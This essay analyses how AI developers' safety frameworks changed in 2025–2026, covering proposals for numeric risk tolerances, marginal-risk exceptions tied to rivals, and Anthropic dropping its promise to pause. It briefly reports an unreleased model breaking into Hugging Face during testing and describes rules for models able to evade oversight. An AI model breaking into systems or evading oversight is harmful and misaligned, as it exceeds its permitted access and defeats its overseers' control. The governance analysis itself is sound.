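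In response to the objections, Koessler and colleagues proposed limiting the thresholds to particular scenarios, especially single events that cause large-scale harm, because AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its makers cannot foresee every consequence. They also suggested that a company could guard against skewed estimates by asking separate groups of assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon, instead of asking one group for an overall estimate.

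Deciding how much risk is acceptable is harder. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, the usual rule is to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, one survey found acceptable yearly likelihoods ranging from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. These regulators had far more data than anyone has about AI, yet their limits differed by a factor of 100,000. Because the choice depends partly on values, Koessler and colleagues considered regulators the most legitimate people to make it.

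They recommended the following procedure for the meantime:

1. Set a limit on the risk.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's capabilities to harm.
3. Use it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would keep the risk below it.
4. Make that capability the trigger for those safeguards, and rely mainly on the trigger when deciding on a release.

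Risk estimates should inform capability triggers but not determine them. A company with good reason to distrust the estimates could keep a threshold that they suggested was too lax. It could also check the risk directly against a limit before a release, and if the risk exceeded the limit, it might have to notify its board or run more tests.

Koessler and colleagues mainly wanted companies to estimate risk early, when setting their triggers. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company makes its main risk judgment at the end, when it has a finished model and a commercial reason to release it. Koessler and colleagues would have allowed a check at that stage too, but in addition to a limit fixed beforehand. Google DeepMind came somewhat closer to their proposal in September 2025 by writing expected harm into its thresholds, though it did not say how much additional harm would count.

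### Working back from a tolerance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) worked this approach out in more detail that February. Most of the team belonged to SaferAI, an AI risk-management organisation. Under the framework, a developer first states its risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. It may describe the harm in words at first, but it must give the probability as a number. One example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

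The developer then chooses a key risk indicator, usually a score on a capability test, to track the danger, and a key control indicator to track how well the safeguards work. Once it has set its risk tolerance and measured the capability, it can work out the minimum standard the safeguards must meet. If it cannot meet that standard, it must stop development until it can.

The invented example of models A and B shows how this works. The developer tolerated 0.05 attacks a year and expected 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success once past the safeguards. The share of attempts that the safeguards let through must therefore satisfy:

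100 × share let through × 0.01 ≤ 0.05

The share that safeguards let through can be no more than 5%, so Model A passes with 2% and Model B fails with 20%. If a more capable model doubled an attacker's chance of success to 2%, its safeguards could let through only 2.5%. An outside tester could check a company's safeguards against a figure like this, but not against a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize".

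Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, would require a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They concede in a footnote that such links between capabilities and risks are still hard to establish. To build them, they suggest surveying experts. For example, cybersecurity specialists might say which tasks a model would have to master before it added ten percentage points to a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company. They want developers to do most of this work before the main training run, when there is less pressure to meet a release date.

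### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

The industry replies that basing thresholds on risk itself is a good ideal, but nobody can yet do it reliably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds explains why most companies chose capability thresholds instead. It calls capabilities an "effective compromise" between risk and the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor measure of danger, since small models can be harmful and large ones harmless. Aviation regulators can limit the rate of catastrophic failures because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail, and AI developers have neither.

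The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that aviation mostly guards against accidents, while safety frameworks are more concerned with people who intend harm. Unlike a worn aircraft part, an attacker will look for the weakest safeguard and may change methods once a company fixes it, so past failure rates are a poor guide to what an attacker will do next.

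In the hypothetical example, because the number of attempts is uncertain, the largest share of them that the safeguards may let through could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. A developer could state its tolerance precisely and still not know what to require of its safeguards.

Campos had answered this objection in 2023 with the history of nuclear power. Engineers in the 1970s also had few accidents to count, but they estimated the risks anyway and improved with practice. American regulators require reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year, and the best plants operating in 2023 had reached about one in a million. The comparison is only partly convincing, because engineers can take a reactor apart and test its components, but nobody can test how many terrorists will try to use a chatbot. Campos accepted that people understand reactors far better than AI models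 but, unlike the industry, concluded that a developer that cannot estimate the risk has not shown that its model is safe. Much of the dispute is therefore about who should bear the burden of proof.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, took a middle position. They acknowledged that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. They advised setting "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, for instance by comparing the threshold with the top of the uncertainty range instead of the average. The choice between the two would have mattered in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, where the average uplift was acceptable by the company's standard but the top of the range was not. Anthropic switched on ASL-3, much as the stricter comparison would have required.

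The objection about uncertainty also applies to the judgments companies now make. As the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, these depend on how well the safeguards will work and how resilient society is, two of the things that make risk so hard to estimate. A company that calls the remaining risk acceptable has taken a view on both, even if it gives no number. Campos and colleagues observe that developers already set a tolerance implicitly through their choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell what it is. The Forum's response, that the acceptable level of risk is ultimately for the public to debate, is reasonable, but companies release models in the meantime.

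Because estimates are uncertain, a company has good reason not to base a release decision on a single one. That uncertainty does less to justify keeping its assumptions private, since publishing a range would at least show where outsiders disagree with it.

### Comparing the frameworks with the standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft with international standards, but did not score the frameworks. The Oxford-led group, which included Campos, found that the frameworks' thresholds were only implicitly connected to the likelihood and severity of harm. A reader could not tell, for example, whether OpenAI's High level stood for the same amount of risk in biology as in cybersecurity. The group recommended explicit procedures for assessing residual risk and for explaining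 how companies weigh it against a model's benefits, if they do.

The frameworks compared well with general risk management standards in some respects. Some use early warning signs to trigger deeper testing, and some provide for reporting serious incidents or for having outsiders test the safeguards by attacking them. The standards rarely cover these practices. They also change slowly, with reviews only every few years.

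SaferAI followed in December with a scored assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which it later revised. The assessors turned the scheme by Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria and scored twelve frameworks on each, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One or two researchers proposed the scores, and others checked them for consistency. Saying that a company "may" do something earned a lower score than committing to do it.

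| Area, each a quarter of the total | Median | Best company | Best marks from all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, was last with 8%. The companies did best at describing who decides whether a model may proceed and how they decide, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Anthropic earned full marks for saying how often it would test its models. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover unfamiliar kinds of risk, and none promised to let outside testers report their findings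 without interference. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

The assessors also gave no developer more than 10% for numerical safeguard targets. This seems harsh on xAI, which requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, a rule that looks like such a target.

SaferAI graded companies against its own proposal, so a low score partly means a company had not adopted SaferAI's approach. The assessors looked only at the commitments in the frameworks, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less in practice. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Other graders have reached different rankings. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

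Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which relied most firmly on capability triggers, received the top score. Google DeepMind's scores for thresholds and risk tolerance fell after it added "risk acceptance criteria" in September, because the new definitions were less precise and the company could justify a release by comparison with its competitors. Companies could therefore adopt the vocabulary of risk management while moving further from what the critics meant by it.

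### What the companies took up

The criticism was published early enough to have influenced every 2025 revision. Campos's post appeared 18 months before OpenAI's rewrite, and Koessler and colleagues published eight months before Google DeepMind's version 2.0. But the delay means that the criticism cannot by itself explain why companies acted in 2025. Something else must have made the advice more useful or harder to ignore, most likely models approaching the biological thresholds and the drafting of the EU code.

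The new frameworks meet only some of the critics' requests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now assess residual risk and require a reasoned case that the safeguards are adequate, as risk managers would expect. Koessler and colleagues also used "risk acceptance criteria" as a general term 14 months before xAI put it in a framework, but the phrase is common in risk management, and both xAI and Google DeepMind could have taken it from the EU code. The critics' central proposal was to state risk tolerance as the probability of a given harm and derive capability thresholds from it, which no framework does. The requests that companies adopted let them make a judgment about risk without the constraint that a numerical tolerance would have placed on it.

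The critics probably had some of their influence through the EU code. Markus Anderljung, one of Koessler's co-authors, and Marta Ziosi, who led the Oxford comparison, were among the vice-chairs who oversaw its drafting. SaferAI's assessors note that their criteria resemble some of the code's provisions. Critics were also gaining influence elsewhere. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and Jessica Newman, a co-author of the Berkeley recommendations, were in the writing group for the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). If the critics shaped Google DeepMind's September text, they most likely did so as advisers to regulators.

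The companies gave the critics little credit. The clearest acknowledgement comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its brief on thresholds cites Koessler and colleagues when explaining why capability thresholds are the practical choice for now. The citation is fair, since they had reached the same conclusion. OpenAI gave four reasons for its revision, and outside criticism was not among them. The influences it acknowledged were Anthropic and Meta, and its criteria for choosing which dangers to track are close to Meta's. Both companies require a danger to be plausible, new, very severe, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI adds that it must be measurable. A company has little reason to hide that it listened to independent experts, so OpenAI's silence counts somewhat against this explanation.

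Every developer could read the criticism, so it is hard to compare companies that were exposed to it with companies that were not. G42 is the closest to a test case because SaferAI worked directly on its framework. G42 scored 90% for both annual outside audits and a management committee on risk, far above most of its peers. It scored only 18% on analysing and evaluating risk, one point above the median, and it did not state a numerical risk tolerance either.

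## The wish for flexibility

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the critics' idea of judging residual risk but not their numerical limit, as a company that wanted to keep its options open would have done. A wish for flexibility is therefore a plausible explanation for the 2025 rewriting, but it is hard to test because almost any change to a rule can make it more flexible in some respect.

A company may have wanted flexibility to fix some rules it had found to work badly, or to match rivals that released similar models with weaker safeguards. Or it may have wanted to get out of a promise to pause, because it now expected to face the circumstances that required a pause and did not intend to do so.

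These motives should lead to different revisions. A company repairing a rule can name the rule, explain what went wrong and replace it with something that serves the same purpose, and some of its repairs should make its own work harder. If the company is concerned about rivals, the new text should mention them and make the safeguards depend on what they do. A company that wants to avoid a pause can be expected to loosen the requirements it expects to miss, around the time it expects to miss them, and leave the ones it already meets unchanged.

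Different motives for flexibility can produce the same wording. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards could replace a rule that had aged badly, leave room to match a competitor, remove a reason to pause, and make enforcement harder for regulators. Companies also seldom say that they changed a safety rule for competitive reasons.

### Anthropic's first year under fixed rules

The best evidence of repair comes from before 2025. When Anthropic published the second version of its policy in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed the first, and reported four lapses:

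- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy listed for testing autonomy without amending the policy, as one reading of the text required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for.

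Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded from them that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies" and that it had to track compliance better.

The lapses only partly support the first lesson. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that staff used the three extra days to improve the tests, so the deadline arguably worked against its own purpose. The sixfold margin required a forecast that nobody could make with confidence. But the missing techniques were standard, and a company that forgets to use them needs better checks on its own work, which was the second lesson.

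Anthropic's changes went well beyond fixing these faults. It extended the testing interval to six months, which dealt with the late tests. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement that staff make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. A model that reached the old threshold for self-replication would now prompt more testing and faster preparation, instead of automatically triggering ASL-3. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons, but the change removed the rule about succeeding at half of a listed set of tasks, which was the part of the 2023 policy that an outsider could most easily have checked.

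OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite is similarly mixed. Replacing the second capability score with a Safeguards Report looks like a repair, since the report takes more work than rerunning a test. Other changes made the process faster. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to validate them. It also asked the Safety Advisory Group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

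Persuasion is harder to classify. OpenAI stopped tracking it because, it said, persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher, said in an interview that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks. But Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, which reported the interview, noted that recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion. Under the old rule, OpenAI could not have released a model that scored any higher with its safeguards on. OpenAI may have sincerely thought that the category didn't belong, but dropping it also removed a possible obstacle to releasing a later model.

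### What the frameworks allow if a rival is less careful

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a short section on marginal risk. It anticipates that another developer might build or release a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. This could raise the danger in the world so far that OpenAI's own safeguards would do less to reduce it. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires, subject to several conditions:

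- It must be able to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
- It may adjust its safeguards only in the area of capability concerned.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

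Elsewhere in the framework, the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary list of evidence includes "the baseline risk from other deployments", which covers other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI attaches none of the five conditions to this evidence. The group could therefore give some weight to a rival's model when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, without necessarily telling the public. OpenAI may intend the conditions to cover such cases, but it doesn't say so in the framework.

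Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework makes the comparison a normal part of deciding whether to release a model that could help people cause harm. Staff may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. Google DeepMind reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". The company does not have to announce that it is relying on this argument or show that its own safeguards are better. It does not list the comparison among the considerations for releasing models that can speed up AI research, but for both kinds of model it may justify its security by pointing to what others do. The April 2026 version keeps the comparison as part of assessing residual risk.

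### Marginal risk when everyone uses the argument

The case for looking at marginal risk is that safeguards have drawbacks. They block some legitimate users, such as biologists with ordinary questions, and take staff away from other safety work. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a company's strict safeguards still have these drawbacks but prevent little harm.

But every company can reason this way at the same time. Suppose the 100 attempts a year in the invented example all go to whichever of two companies has the weaker safeguards, and an attempt that gets past them still has a 1% chance of succeeding.

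| Share let through by Company 1 | Share let through by Company 2 | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 2% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.02 |

If both companies have weak safeguards, either can truthfully say that improving its own would change nothing, because attackers would use the other model. Yet together they are responsible for 0.18 expected attacks a year that they could have prevented. Risk can also accumulate across releases. Ten releases that each add 0.05 expected attacks a year, the limit in the original example, add 0.5 in total.

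Google DeepMind describes the same problem in the overview to its framework, writing that certain safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This is a good argument for common rules, but a company deciding alone can also use it as a reason to do less. Google DeepMind's release criteria do not prevent that.

The objection applies less to OpenAI's conditions. If two companies both followed them, they could not each cite the other, because each would have to be more protective than its rival. No company could use the clause to become less careful than the least careful developer, which is what OpenAI means by avoiding "a race to the bottom on safety". OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, which lets outsiders dispute it but gives competitors something to cite.

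However, the conditions allow careful companies to loosen their safeguards towards the level of the least careful one. In the second row of the table, Company 1 could go from 2% to 19% and still be more protective than Company 2, and the expected number of attacks would stay at 0.2. If Company 2 later improved to 2%, Company 1 would be the weak point. OpenAI's promise to "keep" its safeguards above the other developer's suggests that OpenAI would then have to tighten them again, but the promise sets no deadline.

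Real attackers would not all find the weakest model, so loosening safeguards would usually add some risk. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should account for this, provided the company adds up the effects of successive adjustments instead of dismissing each as too small to matter. But the estimate depends on how many attackers would switch between products, which is at least as hard to determine as the number of attackers.

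The clauses show that both companies wanted some freedom to respond to rivals, though to different degrees. A company interested only in matching its competitors would have preferred Google DeepMind's wording, because OpenAI's conditions would make an adjustment slow and publicly embarrassing. Competitive pressure is more likely to affect OpenAI through its ordinary comparison with other deployments than through this clause.

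### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how an exception to this promise grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also loosen them if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

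As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could lower if competitors did less. Under version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it starts from more modest requirements and will go further if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model would not make even users backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security that could stop a state from stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, and test its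 models and safeguards more thoroughly. It expects to lead the industry, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. In it, Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies partly on a marginal-risk argument because the danger from the whole industry is high, it must describe how its competitors compare, how this affected its decision, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major part of the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Neither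 OpenAI nor Google DeepMind requires anything comparable of its board.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which it describes in an appendix on competitors. These circumstances involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
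| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed their reduction of risk | Yes |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

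The first two promises depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes it will often lack the information and have to use its judgment. These promises also don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

### The reasons, and when they arose

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

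Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a franker explanation on the day of its release, speaking for himself and not the company. He had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He began pushing to drop the promise the following month, so the idea had support inside Anthropic throughout the 2025 rewriting, although the company took another year to act on it.

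Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked when its targets were within reach. It had pushed many teams to cooperate on resisting jailbreaks, which he doubted they would have done otherwise. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the higher thresholds within two years, and staff understood those thresholds to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, and he did not think Anthropic should pause alone.

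He also said that staff felt great pressure to find that a model had not crossed a higher threshold, because finding that it had could force a damaging pause. Karnofsky did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. This unflattering admission deserves more weight than the argument about responsible developers falling behind. It is good evidence that avoiding a pause was a real motive at Anthropic, although Karnofsky presented the change mainly as a repair of a badly designed policy. The two motives are hard to separate because he thought the design flaw was the promise to pause.

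Karnofsky thought that waiting and using the exception when the time came would teach other companies to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He also doubted that using the exception would alarm anyone. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, and he expected a long period in which a company could show neither that its models were safe nor that they were dangerous.

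### How others received the change

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more positively. They point out that the company did not weaken any safeguard it already had. They also compare Anthropic's three options. It could keep its promise and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in return, which they considered the best option.

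They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. By pausing, the company would have shown that it took the danger seriously and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which it admits high risk but justifies release anyway would have less effect. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports. They also observe that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

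The most damaging criticism, which Williams and Freund report some people making, is that Anthropic had let its promise to pause appear more binding than it was. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for that impression. A promise to pause matters only when pausing requires a sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew this one while it expected its models to approach the thresholds where it would have required one. Outsiders who had trusted the company because of the promise therefore never received what they thought they had been offered. Being honest about the change is better than breaking the promise, but it gives them little reason to rely on the next commitment.

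Another objection is to the premise that one company's pause would achieve nothing. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and convince China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. Lifland was answering an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and neither side can point to a precedent.

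Events later in 2026 complicate the idea that developers would not pause. OpenAI had kept its rule about halting development at Critical capability, but said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused work on Astra and announced that it was rewriting the framework. One of its unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, which gave the company another reason for caution. In late September, OpenAI was still working on rules to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

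Anthropic then delayed a training run, although its new policy had not obviously required it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic was evidently willing to accept a short delay of its own choosing, but the pause that Karnofsky feared could have lasted years, so the decision does not show that the company would have kept the old promise.

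### Weighing the motives

The timing suggests that the wish for flexibility is not a complete explanation. Anthropic was already asking for more flexibility in October 2024, and it widened its exception for rivals that month. If developers already wanted flexibility, something else must explain why so much rewriting happened in 2025. The obvious candidate is that models were approaching the thresholds, because a strict rule about a danger that no model poses barely constrains a company.

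The texts give some support to each motive. OpenAI's Safeguards Report fits the motive of repair, and both companies' comparisons with other models fit a concern about rivals. In September 2025, Google DeepMind deleted its sentence about putting development on hold. That deletion fits a wish to avoid a pause, but it fits legal caution just as well, and the company presented the revision as a way to strengthen the framework.

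The closest OpenAI came to stating a competitive reason in April 2025 was mentioning the growing number of developers, which it gave as a reason to share its safety work. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) warned more bluntly of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", but it was describing the industry, not explaining his own company's policy.

Anthropic's argument about collective action is hard to assess because its conclusion is exactly what would serve the company's commercial interest. One way to separate the two motives is to look for commitments that would have put the company at little competitive disadvantage. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or investment for the safety goals, and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Anthropic could have adopted both without waiting for anyone, but version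 3.0 contained neither. This suggests that the company wanted fewer commitments in general, not only fewer of those that would have put it at a disadvantage.

Comparing companies helps little because all of them had rivals, but comparing parts of Anthropic's policy is more informative. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, which were already running, and turned the security standard it did not expect to reach in time into a recommendation for the industry. We would expect this from a developer avoiding a pause. The new threshold for AI research is more ambiguous. Anthropic removed the lower of its two thresholds, which it had struggled to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6, along with the duty to make a case that it had reduced the associated risks to an acceptable level. It had good reason to replace a threshold it could no longer measure, but doing so also removed an obligation that its next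 model might have triggered.

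## Whether the new wording loosened or tightened what developers commit to

A rewritten rule can be stricter or looser than the old one, whatever the company's reasons for changing it. A company that wants more freedom can still take on new duties, and one that sincerely tries to fix a rule can leave a gap. The table compares OpenAI's frameworks of December 2023 and April 2025, Google DeepMind's of February 2025 and April 2026, and Anthropic's policies of May 2025 and February 2026. It omits Meta and xAI because neither had a finished framework before 2025.

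| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Little changed: High and Critical capability | Mixed: figures removed from two thresholds, lower thresholds added | Looser: one of two AI research thresholds removed |
| What the company must show | Mixed: a Safeguards Report, but no maximum score for the safeguarded model | Tighter: an assessment of residual risk at the lower thresholds too | Mixed: an estimate of the remaining risk, but no duty to show that the risk from automated AI research is acceptable |
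| Who decides | Little changed: the chief executive, with board oversight | Little changed: an unnamed internal body | Tighter: the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some Risk Reports |
| What the rules cover | Mixed: persuasion removed, AI agents used only by staff included | Tighter: manipulation and some internal use added | Tighter: Risk Reports on all public models and some internal ones |
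| When work must stop | Mixed: an earlier halt at Critical capability, but an easier way to end it | Looser: no mention of putting development on hold | Looser: no promise to pause whatever rivals do |
| What allows an exception | Looser: a rival's weaker safeguards, under conditions | Looser: similar models already available to the public | Looser: rivals' conduct helps set the requirements |
| What an outsider can verify | Looser: no limit on what the public model can do | Looser: fewer figures, and unpublished scenarios | Tighter: regular published estimates of risk |

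By this count, the developers loosened eight of the 21 items, tightened five, did some of both in another five and barely changed three. These totals depend on how finely one divides the clauses, so the kinds of change matter more. Most of the tightening concerns what a company must assess, write down and have approved, while most of the loosening concerns when it must stop, what excuses it may use and whether outsiders can detect violations.

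### OpenAI's new duties and missing standard

In April 2025 OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. The Safeguards Report partly fulfils that promise, because it requires more of staff than the old procedure of running the capability tests a second time. OpenAI also applies the framework to significant AI agents that only its own staff use, and asks for separate safeguards against a model that causes harm on its own initiative.

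*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, called the new version "clearly better" and its structure more sensible, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that the safeguards will hold. A report that gives the safeguards a 99% chance of working and one that gives them 70% could both support a finding that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

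OpenAI could answer much of this objection without rewriting the rule. Its framework already has staff set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, such as the share of dangerous requests a filter must catch. If OpenAI published those thresholds before testing, outsiders could compare the test results with them. In the framework, OpenAI promises information about the safeguards but not the thresholds.

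OpenAI also narrowed the list of dangers that can block a release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, emphasised the removal of persuasion, although OpenAI still bans using its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations. Nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI reasonably justified the change for nuclear weapons by arguing that building one takes fissile material and classified knowledge, and that nobody can study the danger fully outside a classified setting. Still, under the 2023 rule, each of these dangers could have stopped a release on its own.

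OpenAI also loosened a smaller commitment, to safety drills. In 2023 it had made one team responsible for running them and helping to arrange outside audits. According to its 2025 change log, OpenAI "deprioritizes" drills in favour of having testers continuously attack the safeguards. This may find more technical faults, but a drill also shows whether managers can make a decision in an emergency, which OpenAI would need to do several times in 2026.

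### Google DeepMind's version 3.1

In September 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that it would accept the risk from a model past a CCL "if, for example," certain conditions held. In version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, it shortened this to "if". The edit tightens the commitment because the old wording explicitly left room for accepting a risk on grounds that the framework does not list. But Google DeepMind would have to write "only if" to rule out other grounds. The listed conditions are also broad, since the company may accept any level of security that it judges "adequate".

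The rule requiring an internal body to approve an external release first is firmer. It guarantees a decision, though the framework does not specify which body makes it or how much risk that body may accept.

Version 3.1 tightened several other rules:

- A model that reaches the new lower threshold for CBRN weapons needs an assessment of residual risk, though not a full safety case.
- Google DeepMind turned its approach to misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, into a working rule. The September version described thresholds for this danger as illustrations and attached no acceptance criteria to them. Now a model that can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough to threaten human control must undergo periodic assessments.
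- It raised the recommended security for models past the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation thresholds, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

The rule on internal use also changed. In September 2025 the company required adequate safeguards before "large scale" internal use of a model that could greatly speed up AI research. The April version covers "high-risk" internal use, such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems. The new wording fits the danger better, since ten engineers who let a model run experiments unsupervised may create more risk than 10,000 employees who use it to draft emails. But it also gives the company more to interpret, because deciding which uses are high-risk takes more judgment than counting users.

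Google DeepMind loosened its rule on when to test a model again. Under the September version, it would reassess an updated model that had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1, it would do so only if staff also believe that the improvement could undermine the reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. The company can therefore skip a full assessment of a more capable model, based partly on a view of the risk that the assessment would have tested. Lighter checks after each round of later training reduce this problem but don't remove it.

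The company's first threshold for AI research has a different weakness. A model reaches it when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result, so the company could confirm this only after the acceleration had begun. The company uses alert thresholds to get earlier warning, but it also chooses where to set those.

### A study that found no guarantees

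The harshest criticism of OpenAI's 2025 framework came that September from Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They examined what the framework would let OpenAI do rather than what it appeared to promise. Their method comes from affordance theory, which studies how an object's design makes some actions easier and others harder. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents it.

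They first compared the dangers OpenAI tracks with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories. They then graded each clause that governs the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee by whether it allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action. They treated only demands and refusals as impossible to work around.

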